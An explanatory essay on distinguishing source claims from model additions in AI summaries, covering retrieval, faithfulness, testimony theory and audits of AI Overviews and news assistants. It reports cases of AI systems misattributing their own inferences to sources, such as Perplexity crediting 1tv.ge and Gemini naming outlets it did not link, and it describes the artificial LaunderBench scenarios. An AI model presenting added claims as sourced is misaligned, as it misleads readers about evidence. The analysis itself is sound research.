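# Telling Source Claims from Model Additions in AI Summaries

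## How an AI summary mixes its source with its own additions

An AI summary is a text that a language model writes from other people's texts. The most widely seen kind is the AI Overview, the written answer that Google places above its search results. Chatbots that search the web also produce summaries, as do phones that condense a batch of notifications into one line. Each of these systems is an AI intermediary, meaning that it restates sources for readers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion people who encounter AI Overviews, and adds that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the answer.

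A primary text is an original report, study or statement. People have long written derivative texts, which take their content from other texts, such as encyclopedia entries and news stories about medical papers. Writers of derivative texts have conventions for showing where the borrowed material ends. Quotation marks show that the exact words are someone else's. "According to the ministry" attributes a claim to the ministry, so the writer can report the claim accurately even if it is false. A footnote lets readers check the source. Phrases such as "which suggests", "presumably" or "by my arithmetic" mark the writer's own contribution. Much journalism uses these conventions carelessly, but a reader who knows them can usually tell a reported fact from a reporter's guess.

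AI search answers still have footnotes, in the form of links. How much a reader can learn from a link depends on how the system produces the answer.

### From a query to a cited answer

AI summaries usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, which developers also call grounding. A system fetches documents relevant to the question and gives them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Google described its own version in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners. Schwartz (2026) reproduced the document's main steps in November in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

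Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of the queries worded as questions. Before the model writes an overview, Google's search system returns a ranked list of pages, checks them for relevance, and passes short extracts, called snippets, to the model. A caveat outside the snippet may therefore never reach the model.

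The model may also run further searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. AI Mode, Google's more conversational search feature, draws on shopping data and the Knowledge Graph, the company's database of facts, as well as web pages, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025).

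In the standard design, as the tutorial *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes it, the system appends the retrieved documents to the prompt that contains the question. The model then writes the summary by continuing this combined text word by word.

According to Google, the model writes the response from the results it found and then cites pages that support the information, a step the company calls corroboration. Google's earlier page *AI features and your website* describes models identifying more supporting pages while the response is still being generated. If these descriptions are accurate, a link could lead to a page that agrees with a sentence but did not supply it. Readers also may not see every supporting page. Schwartz reports that when Google's systems choose which links to display, they weigh relevance and quality against a clear layout and a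 diverse set of sources.

Google's developer documentation shows what one of these links contains. In its example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, and the answer has two sentences. Google attaches an annotation to the sentence "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final." The annotation contains a web address, a page title and two numbers, 0 and 56, which mark where the covered text starts and stops. The annotation has no field for whether the sentence copies the page, condenses it or goes beyond it.

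### Two routes into the same paragraph

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numerical weights inside it, until it predicts text well, and many facts in the training text leave a usable trace there. Researchers call this information, which the model holds before anyone types a query, parametric knowledge. It can be enough to answer a question without any documents, and *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) examines how reliably models can reach it under that condition.

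Retrieval adds to this store without replacing it. The standard formula for retrieval-augmented generation makes that visible. With x for the question, d for a retrieved document and y for the answer, it runs:

P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

The sum runs over the retrieved documents. P(d | x) is the weight that the retrieval step gives to each document. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes P(y | x, d) as the probability of the answer conditioned on both the question and the document. The mixing happens in this last factor, because the trained model computes it using what training left in its weights as well as the document. A retrieved page makes its own content more likely to appear in the answer, but the probability of other content stays above zero.

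The survey rightly counts this combination as an advantage, since a model needs parametric knowledge to read the documents at all. For example, it has to know that "the Fed" is a central bank before it can summarise a story about interest rates. An engineer therefore cannot remove what the model learned in training and still get a summary. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* treats a model's use of text in its prompt as inherently different from its use of parametric knowledge, and identifies conflicts between the two as a particular difficulty.

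Sometimes the whole answer comes from the model's training. Google notes in its documentation for Firebase, its platform for app developers, that a model with access to the search tool doesn't have to use it. The response then includes no source data, which the developer can see. A single clause that comes from training is harder to spot, because it can appear in a sentence that has a link, in the same tone as the words around it.

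The same article can reach a model through both training and retrieval. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a guide from Britain's competition regulator to the rules it has imposed on Google, lists information on how publishers' content is used both to "train and ground" AI services. A model may have been trained on a newspaper story last year and retrieve it today, and readers of the answer could not tell which of the two supplied a given phrase. Useful definitions therefore compare the summary with the source and do not depend on how the model works internally. A source-derived claim is one that appears in the source or follows from it. Any other claim in the summary is model-added, whether it is true or false.

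### An invented drug trial

The following example is made up. Suppose a short report of a drug trial reads:

> The trial enrolled 120 adults. Pain fell 18% with the drug and 11% with placebo. A larger trial is needed.

An AI intermediary turns it into this:

> In a trial of 120 adults, the drug beat placebo by 7 percentage points. It is well tolerated.

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a sentence can depend on a source. Quotation repeats the source's words, compression shortens its content, and inference draws a conclusion that the source does not state explicitly. The invented summary contains no quotation, though it would have if it had copied "A larger trial is needed." The phrase "In a trial of 120 adults" is compression, and a reader could quickly confirm it against the source.

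The 7 percentage points are an inference. The report doesn't give that figure, which comes from subtracting 11 from 18. The subtraction is correct, so the claim is source-derived, but reporting the difference in percentage points is still a choice. It would be equally correct to calculate from the same two numbers that the fall in pain was 64% larger with the drug than with placebo, which sounds far more impressive. "Beat" goes a little further, since some readers will take it to mean that the researchers had ruled out chance, and the report includes no statistical test.

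Real AI summaries contain inferences like this. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly gave the number of fugitives in a news story as three, although the word "three" was nowhere in the story. A checker that only looked for matching words would have marked the number as an addition. Xu and colleagues found a more misleading inference in an AI Overview, which stated that the 2026 Oscars were "scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m." The cited pages had no end time for that ceremony. One gave roughly that time for the previous year's show, and another put the usual length at three and a half hours. The time is a sensible estimate, but "scheduled" presents it as an announcement.

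"It is well tolerated" is model-added, because the invented report doesn't mention side effects. The phrase is common in write-ups of drug trials, so it may have come from the model's training, but it would be model-added wherever it came from. Xu and colleagues' data include a real example, the claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket-selling site that none of the cited pages mentioned.

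Researchers who check summaries usually begin by splitting them into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be tested one at a time. The invented summary contains three such claims, covering the enrolment, the difference from placebo and the tolerability. Real summaries are longer. Xu and colleagues extracted 98,020 atomic claims from 7,491 overviews, about 13 per overview, and the median overview linked to eight pages. Researchers then test each claim for citation support by checking whether the page cited for it backs it. In that study, 11.0% of claims failed this test.

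Such a test would miss the dropped call for a larger trial, because the checker looks up only claims that appear in the summary. Yet of the summary's changes, this one may matter most to a patient, who now reads a preliminary result as a settled one. The call was omitted in the ordinary sense of the word, but Xu and colleagues use the label "omitted" for nearly the opposite, a claim that appears in the overview but not in the cited pages.

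A careful human writer could have included the same content and shown which parts came from the report: "According to the trial report, pain fell 18% with the drug and 11% with placebo, a gap of 7 points by my subtraction. The report does not cover side effects, though I understand the drug is well tolerated." In the AI version, a link to the report would look the same after the enrolment figure as after the remark on tolerability. Wei and colleagues criticise ordinary citations for this, because they leave users to guess whether a sentence quotes, summarises or infers.

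An AI label, a notice that AI made the text, would not help readers tell the source's claims from the model's additions. It applies to the whole summary and doesn't show what supports each claim. A provenance label marks a single sentence or claim and shows where it came from and how it depends on that source. Some researchers now train models to add these labels while writing.

### Faithful and true

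A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. People often use the word "hallucination" for failures of either kind, but the invented trial shows why the two need separate names. Suppose a different study has established that patients tolerate the drug well. The added sentence is then accurate but still unfaithful, because a reader who attributes it to this trial will believe something false about the trial. Or suppose the report contains a misprint, and pain really fell 8% with the drug. A summary that repeats the 18% is then faithful but false. The same is true of the inference based on that figure, since the drug actually did 3 points worse than placebo.

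The distinction has been standard in summarisation research since *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which also separated two kinds of unfaithful content. Intrinsic hallucinations distort information in the source, while extrinsic hallucinations add information that a reader could not directly infer from it. The Coachella claim was extrinsic. The AI Overview's description of Artemis II as orbiting the Moon was intrinsic, because its cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

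In the 2020 experiments, more than 70% of single-sentence summaries contained one kind of unfaithful content or the other. Most of it was additions, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. Those systems are far behind today's, so the percentages are only of historical interest. One finding is still relevant, which is that models trained on large amounts of text before they learned to summarise had the highest share of true additions. Broader training can therefore make unfaithful additions more accurate, and readers are less likely to notice an addition that contains no mistake.

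In its 2025 explanation of AI Overviews, Google wrote that the overviews show only information supported by high-quality web results, and that they therefore generally do not hallucinate as other systems might. Support from web results makes an overview faithful to its sources, but the overview is accurate only to the extent that those sources are. Google acknowledges in the same document that little good material exists for uncommon or nonsensical searches, and that it has had to work at keeping satirical and misleading pages out of the answers. It also acknowledges that AI Mode may misinterpret a page or miss context, which is a failure of faithfulness even when the page is accurate.

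When a summary cites several sources, it can be faithful to one and contradict another. Xu and colleagues give the example of *Good Grief*, the first feature film Dan Levy directed. The AI Overview dated it to 2024, matching the Netflix page it cited, but it also cited a Hollywood Reporter page that gave 2023. A reader who saw only the Overview's sentence would not know that the sources disagreed.

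## Why readers need to know where a claim came from

A reader who accepts the AI Overview's date for *Good Grief* is taking someone's word for it. Philosophers call this way of learning testimony, whether it comes from a friend reporting a football score or a witness in court. Gelfert's entry *Testimony* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) notes that most philosophers accept it as an important source of knowledge but argue about how and when it works. Much of that argument concerns what a hearer relies on when a speaker vouches for a claim.

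### Vouching for a claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares being told by a stranger that the home team won with being told by a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't all come from other testimony. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it, which is roughly how a tourist treats a passer-by's directions to a hotel.

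AI summaries cause problems for both reductionists and non-reductionists. A reductionist has to decide whose reliability to assess, and assessing the linked newspaper is a mistake if the model added the claim. A non-reductionist may keep believing what they read until they see a warning sign, but there is no such sign when an addition has the same tone as the sentence before it.

Two further accounts describe what passes from speaker to hearer. On the inheritance view, the hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence. If someone standing at a taco truck phones a friend to say it's busy, the friend's belief rests on the caller's view of the queue. Likewise, a belief that pain fell 18% in the invented drug trial rests on the trial's measurements, but nothing in that trial supports the remark about tolerability. On the assurance view, the speaker's guarantee justifies the belief. The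 encyclopedia reports a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that challenges this view. Someone eavesdrops as one friend tells another that the ice cream shop is open. The eavesdropper receives no guarantee, yet seems to have as good a reason to believe it as the friend who was told.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a language model can't guarantee anything. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, so on this account a machine can't assert anything. They use Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't committed itself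 to defending the claim. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

"Worthless" seems too strong, and Sparrow and Flenady soften it themselves. They allow that a person of sound judgment who has watched a machine perform reliably over time may vouch for it. In that case, the person's assurance rests largely on the reliability they observed.

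In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which is that human assertion depends on a speaker who takes the listener's goals into account, and current models lack that attitude. Almotahari suggests these models may be more like reliable clocks, which people can learn from even though clocks don't tell anyone anything. The paper also quotes the best-known reply, from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller. They point out that an airport announcement has the same function and teaches passengers the same thing whether an employee or a computer makes it, and ask why only one of them should count as an assertion.

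A passenger looking for the right gate can ignore the difference because the airport stands behind both announcements. In an AI summary, a publisher or a researcher stands behind the claims taken from the source, but it may be that nobody ever asserted a claim the model added. Ted Mark's abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) treats model output as indirect report, like "the doctor said you should rest". A user may believe a claim on this basis only if an authority on the subject actually asserted it, the model reliably reports the assertion, and the user has good reason to think so. The remark on tolerability fails the first condition if the trial's researchers are the authority. Strictly, so does the inferred gap of 7 percentage points, so Mark's account needs some allowance for such claims.

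The same dispute has played out less formally on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic. In November 2025, the user TsviBT argued in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that people shouldn't share model output as though someone had written it. People who assert things stake some reputation on them, so others can track who is good at what, ask follow-up questions and trace a chain of claims back to its "root testimony". TsviBT writes that claims without a source "masquerade as consensus".

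Several replies to *LLM-generated text is not testimony* rejected the premise. One commenter cared mostly about how well a text matches the world, whatever produced it. Another considered recent models more reliable than most people, and called human reliability "a very low bar to clear". The most useful reply compared two imaginary posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Anyone can easily check that the number works. The second is a collection of war veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turns out to have produced both, only the number still has any value. AI summaries are mostly closer to the veterans' accounts, because few readers can confirm a claim about a drug trial from the sentence alone.

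### What an unmarked addition costs

A calculation with assumed numbers gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose 89% of a summary's claims come from the source, in line with the 11% that failed Xu and colleagues' citation test. Suppose also, using made-up figures, that 95% of the claims from the source are true and 60% of the added claims are.

A reader who can't tell source claims from model additions can at best give every claim the average confidence of about 91% (0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.60). Marking the claims lets the reader be 95% confident in those from the source and 60% confident in those the model added.

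Squared error is a standard way to score such confidence levels. A reader with confidence r in a claim scores (1 − r)² if it is true and r² if it is false, and lower is better. In a group of claims of which a share t are true, the expected score is

t(1 − r)² + (1 − t)r² = t(1 − t) + (r − t)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no choice of r can remove. The second is the penalty for holding the wrong confidence, and it is zero for the marked reader. Now write s for the source-derived share, and p and q for the share of true claims among the source-derived and the added. The unmarked reader's confidence is too low by (1 − s)(p − q) on source-derived claims and too high by s(p − q) on added ones. Squaring these and weighting them by the size of each group gives the average penalty:

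s(1 − s)²(p − q)² + (1 − s)s²(p − q)² = s(1 − s)(p − q)²

With the assumed numbers, this comes to 0.89 × 0.11 × 0.35², or about 0.012. Marking would cut the reader's expected error by about 15%, from 0.081 to 0.069.

The 0.012 gain is modest, but it comes almost entirely from the added claims, where the penalty is 0.097 per claim, compared with 0.0015 for the rest. Under the assumed numbers, about half of all false claims are additions, although additions make up only a ninth of the text. A reader with time to check one claim would catch an error 40% of the time by choosing an added claim, and 9% of the time by choosing at random. For a busy reader, this is probably a better argument for marking additions than the 0.012 gain.

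The gain depends most on the gap between p and q, because the formula squares it. If additions were true 20% of the time, the gain would rise to 0.055. If they were as accurate as the source-derived claims, it would be zero. For a given gap, the gain is largest when the summary is half source and half addition, and almost zero when additions are very rare. If a system caught only half of the additions and labelled the others source-derived, the gain would fall to 0.0056, a little under half the gain from accurate marking.

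This assumes that the reader of an unmarked summary knows the average accuracy of its claims. A reader who believes that everything in the summary came from the source, and so is 95% confident in every claim, would gain slightly more from marking, about 0.0135. A reader who knows the subject can already spot some of the doubtful claims and would gain less.

### One article, three summaries

Knowing that a claim came from a source isn't always enough. Sometimes a reader needs to know which source.

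Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds of being true, then sees it in an article that would be four times as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false. Statisticians call that factor of four a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds by it. The reader should now hold odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

If the reader instead sees the article only through three differently worded AI summaries and treats each as independent evidence, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1 (98.5%). The odds should still be 4 to 1, because the second and third summaries would have repeated the article whether or not it was right. The reader would expect to be wrong once in 65 such cases but would be wrong once in five.

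People mistook repeated claims for independent evidence long before AI. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives the example of David, who hears from Carol that Alice is a liar and from Bob that Alice is a cheat, when both are relying on Eve. AI tools make this mistake easier because they can reword one article any number of times, leaving no shared phrasing to reveal the copying. Asking a second chatbot is a weak check for a related reason. Magnus writes in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that someone who consults several chatbots is little better off than someone who consults one.

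Some models make the same error when they read. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on sets of five web pages about invented facts, such as the founding of Veramoor in 1204. All the pages in a set led back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven of the models presented these claims as established in 29% to 96% of 100 scenarios. The other five did so in 0% to 5%. Those five still accepted 79% to 100% of matched claims backed by independent primary records, so general caution doesn't explain their low rates.

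Even some of the good scores depended on how the weak page was written. Jiao and colleagues gave every page the same neutral style, so that only the citations between pages revealed the shared origin. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet then accepted most of the claims.

In one of their tests, which bears directly on marking, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly when asked outright. When the next step in the process received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. When it also received GPT-4o's own label for the evidence, only 3 did. The result shows that a writer can judge provenance correctly and still fail to convey that judgment in ordinary prose. It doesn't show that people would respond to the label as well as the models did, because the scenarios are artificial and all the readers were models.

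### What fluent prose used to tell a reader

Readers who can't check a claim often judge the writing instead. Economists and biologists use signalling theory to explain why observers rely on some displays and ignore others. According to the theory, a signal is informative when it is easier to produce for those who have a quality than for those who lack it. Fluent writing about physics used to be such a signal, because learning to write like a physicist took years of contact with physicists, and most people who put in those years learned some physics.

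Magnus uses Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between proficiency in a field's language and the expertise to contribute to the field. Some people have always had only the proficiency, but in humans the two usually go together. Chatbots break this link because training on expert text gives a model the style whether or not the content is right.

Suppose 80% of competent writers and 20% of incompetent ones can produce a polished paragraph on a subject. Polish then has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the article in the previous example. If everyone gets a free tool that raises both figures to 95%, the ratio drops to 1, and polish no longer helps readers judge who is competent. Experts also lose, because good prose no longer sets them apart.

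Human writers often become vaguer or admit they don't know when they reach the limits of their knowledge. In a summary, a model can write a claim it added as smoothly as one from the source, so readers can't use smoothness to tell them apart.

Magnus goes further and argues that chatbots cannot distinguish conjecture from assertion at all, so a confident tone never means anything. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and the claim now looks overstated. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus answered that the Veramoor date "traces to a single anonymous guess", the kind of warning a careful human would give. But GPT-4o-mini called the same date widely documented. A reader who doesn't know how a particular model behaves can't treat the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim is well supported.

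### When a track record is enough

If an AI intermediary is reliable enough, its readers may not need to know where each claim came from. Few people who look up a date in an encyclopedia ask who supplied it, and the encyclopedia's good record seems to be enough for them.

This view has respectable support in philosophy. Testimonial reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if reliable processes produced it, whether or not anyone vouched for it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, takes the similar position that an AI system doesn't need to understand the truth so long as it can reliably track it.

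*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers and rejects the argument that users should adopt a system's answers outright if it reliably outperforms them. On this argument, mixing in their own weaker reasons would only lower the accuracy. A list of sources might even do harm, by tempting people to second-guess a more accurate system.

The formula for the marking gain partly supports this side. If 89% of the claims still come from the source, but 99.5% of those claims and 95% of the additions are true, then 99% of all the claims in the summary are true. Marking then reduces the expected error by only 0.0002, a sixtieth of the earlier figure. For a reader who only wants true answers, the marks would hardly be worth the clutter.

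High average accuracy isn't enough, though, since the summary that was right 91% of the time had additions little better than a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from David Barnett. Rebecca, who is reliable, reports bad traffic on one motorway, and Umar, who isn't, reports that another is clear. A driver has no way to tell which of them is the better source. Some reliabilists have to conclude that the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which critics find absurd, since the two reports look the same to the driver. A summary that doesn't mark its additions can leave readers in the same position, with reliable and unreliable claims in one paragraph and no way to tell them apart.

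A track record also has to carry over to the next question. With a human expert it usually does, because someone who gets the familiar parts of a subject right is probably sound a little beyond them. Magnus found that this failed with ChatGPT, which correctly explained inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, but then gave a flatly wrong account of an obscure thesis related to it. Today's models make fewer such errors, but companies still change their models between uses, and one version's record on one kind of question may not hold for another. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes the general point that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognize its limits in a specific case.

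Lange proposes that users should defer strongly to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back when a claim falls outside the field in which the system has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. The last two conditions are hard to apply without knowing what an answer is based on. An authority that disagrees may have read better sources, and agreement may only mean that both relied on the same article.

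The comparison with encyclopedias is also less favourable to AI than it first looks. Magnus recalls that Wikipedia caused similar alarm twenty years ago and that people mostly got over it. They did so partly because Wikipedia had explicit policies and changed them to make misinformation harder to insert. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article on a given day also sees the same text, so one reader's correction helps the next, whereas an AI answer may have only one reader.

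Reliability does not prevent double counting. Three completely faithful summaries of one article still provide only one article's evidence, and a reader who counts them as three articles will still end up at 64 to 1. A good record of making true claims also doesn't establish what a particular source said, and readers need to know that to quote a study, dispute it or drop a belief after its retraction.

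Somebody also has to compile the system's track record by comparing its claims with something other than the system. A similar problem arises in the philosophical debate over reductionism about testimony, where a hearer who checks Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, is still relying on testimony. Auditors need to know where each claim came from to make the comparison, though ordinary readers might not need to know if the auditors do.

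*Grading the Narrators* (2026) offers a way to combine the two positions. It draws on the scholars of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad, who graded the reliability of every person in the chain that had passed down a report. The paper proposes doing the same for AI systems, where a claim passes through at least four links: the original source, the software that extracts the text, the model that takes it in and the model that writes the answer. Any link can drop, distort or invent something. Track records matter under this scheme, but each belongs to one link, so readers can't use them without knowing which links a claim passed through. Marchal and colleagues also call for technical systems that record provenance, although they start from a reliabilist position.

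The track-record argument is strongest when a reader asks a single low-stakes question in a field where someone has tested the system, and won't combine the answer with anything else. An example is asking who won Euro 2024. Asking whether a drug is well tolerated usually doesn't meet these conditions, because a patient is likely to weigh the answer alongside a doctor's advice and a leaflet, and all three may be based on the same trial.

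## Audits of AI answers against their cited sources

Measuring how often AI answers depart from their sources requires comparing the answers with the cited pages. Since 2025, several teams have done this with products that the public uses. Their headline figures for unsupported content range from 11% to more than half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

### Reviews by journalists

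The largest review by human readers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to these shared questions and 353 to questions that individual broadcasters had added.

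The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They rated the answer's accuracy, including that of any quotations, and whether its cited sources supported its claims. They also looked for opinions presented as facts, slanted wording that the assistant had attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". They rated accuracy problems as "significant issues" if they could materially mislead a reader, and smaller errors as "some issues".

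The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Poor sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant issue with those quotations.

Some of the errors are easy to miss even with the source open. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation "following" a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. Perplexity quoted a trade union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions", but the words in the BBC article were "savage pay cuts". In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and presented its own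 bad inference as the broadcaster's reporting: "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

The 31% includes answers whose links failed to support them and answers with no link to a specific page. Gemini gave no such link in 42% of its answers. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Based on the counts in the appendix, the combined rate for the three assistants other than Gemini is about 18%, and Gemini accounts for 57% of all the significant sourcing problems in the study.

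The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants used their journalism. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" while linking to some other outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU report suggests that Gemini was following the instruction only in its wording. Few people add such an instruction when they ask about the news, so the 72% is probably too high for ordinary use, though it's hard to say by how much.

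Other parts of the design favoured the assistants. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' software from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test. They also chose questions that most of them had covered, and didn't try to mislead the assistants. The results varied a lot by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different list of 30 questions could easily have changed the 45% figure by several percentage points.

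The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. The foreword includes a call for regulators to hold AI companies to account, and CBC/Radio-Canada, a participant, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time. Each broadcaster's project team did check that the significant ratings had clear evidence. This should have removed many false alarms, but it would have caught few of the problems that the first journalist overlooked.

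### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had run a first round on its own in December 2024, so its results can be roughly compared over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers are treated as independent samples, this 14-point fall has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

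Another difference is that the BBC tested paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round's results look worse. But coordinating 22 broadcasters in the second round meant settling the questions further in advance, so fewer of them were about breaking news, which assistants handle badly. That should have made the results look better. The assistants probably did improve, but the two figures are not enough to calculate a precise rate of progress.

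No second international round seems to have appeared since. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures from October 2025. OpenAI and Google have long since replaced the models tested, GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. The 45% figure therefore describes chatbots in mid-2025 and is a poor guide to how they perform now. More regular testing may come from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation whose *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first of a planned series of reports from its own AI benchmark.

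*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, is a narrower test by journalists that is often cited alongside the broadcasters' study. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Across 1,600 queries, the tools got more than 60% wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The 60% can't be compared with the broadcasters' 31%, because this test measures whether a tool can trace a passage back to its origin. A tool could fail at that and still summarise a page faithfully once it had found the right one.

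### Checking 98,020 claims with a model

Careful human checking is slow, and some of the broadcasters' journalists needed several hours for one answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model instead, which let them check almost every AI Overview they collected in 40 days.

One audit used software to collect Google's AI overviews each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. The software took the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States in 19 categories, typed each one into a fresh browser with no search history, and saved any overview that appeared, along with its links. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. The software then downloaded the cited pages, except those on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which are hard to open automatically.

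Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, first split each overview into atomic claims, with instructions to leave out opinions, advice and anything too vague to check. It then received the claims and the text of every cited page the software had been able to download, and gave each claim one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Share of claims | Example from an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
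| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely or by inference | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars are scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
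| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

The last three verdicts make up the 11.0% of claims that failed. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and another 7.0% were missing from all the text the software had retrieved. Vague claims passed, though a stricter judge might have failed some, such as the estimated end time for the Oscars.

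The test is also lenient in that a claim passed if any of the overview's cited pages, typically eight, supported it. A reader who opened only the link beside a claim that passed could therefore find no support for it there.

### How far to trust the 11%

Xu and colleagues tested both of Grok's steps against human judgment. For the splitting step, two people reviewed 1,379 claims from 100 overviews and found only 24 faulty ones. They also found 273 facts that Grok had failed to extract, about one in six of the total. In the paper's worked example, the overview lists ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as the channels showing the 2026 NFL draft, but the extracted claims cover all of them except ESPN. If the missing facts failed about as often as the rest, the 11% failure rate would hardly change, but the overviews would contain more failures than the study counted.

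To check the verdicts, the two people re-judged 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with Grok on 98. They upheld all 60 failures, so Grok doesn't seem to have flagged problems that weren't there. The two verdicts they disagreed with, one Clear and one Vague, were too lenient.

That single Clear verdict matters because 85% of all the claims were rated Clear. If the claim was unsupported, and not just less directly supported than Grok thought, and if 5% of all Clear verdicts had the same fault, the failure rate would rise from 11% to about 15%. But one error in a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about a quarter. Checking more of the Clear verdicts would have been more useful than checking more of the failures.

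Correcting for other sources of error would lower the failure rate. The software couldn't read social media pages, which made up 14.2% of the links and may have supported some of the claims marked as failures. Xu and colleagues estimated the effect by assuming that when an overview cited a social media page, that page supported all of the overview's Incorrect or Omitted claims. Under this assumption, the failure rate falls to about 5.3%.

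This lower bound on the failure rate looks too low by the study's own rules. If a newspaper contradicts a claim and a YouTube video supports it, the claim should move from Incorrect to Ambiguous, and Ambiguous claims still fail. Only Omitted claims could change from failing to passing if the unread videos and posts were checked. About 61.8% of those claims were in overviews with a social media link, and excluding them leaves a failure rate of roughly 6.7%. The real rate is probably well above that, because this figure assumes that every unread video and post contained the missing fact.

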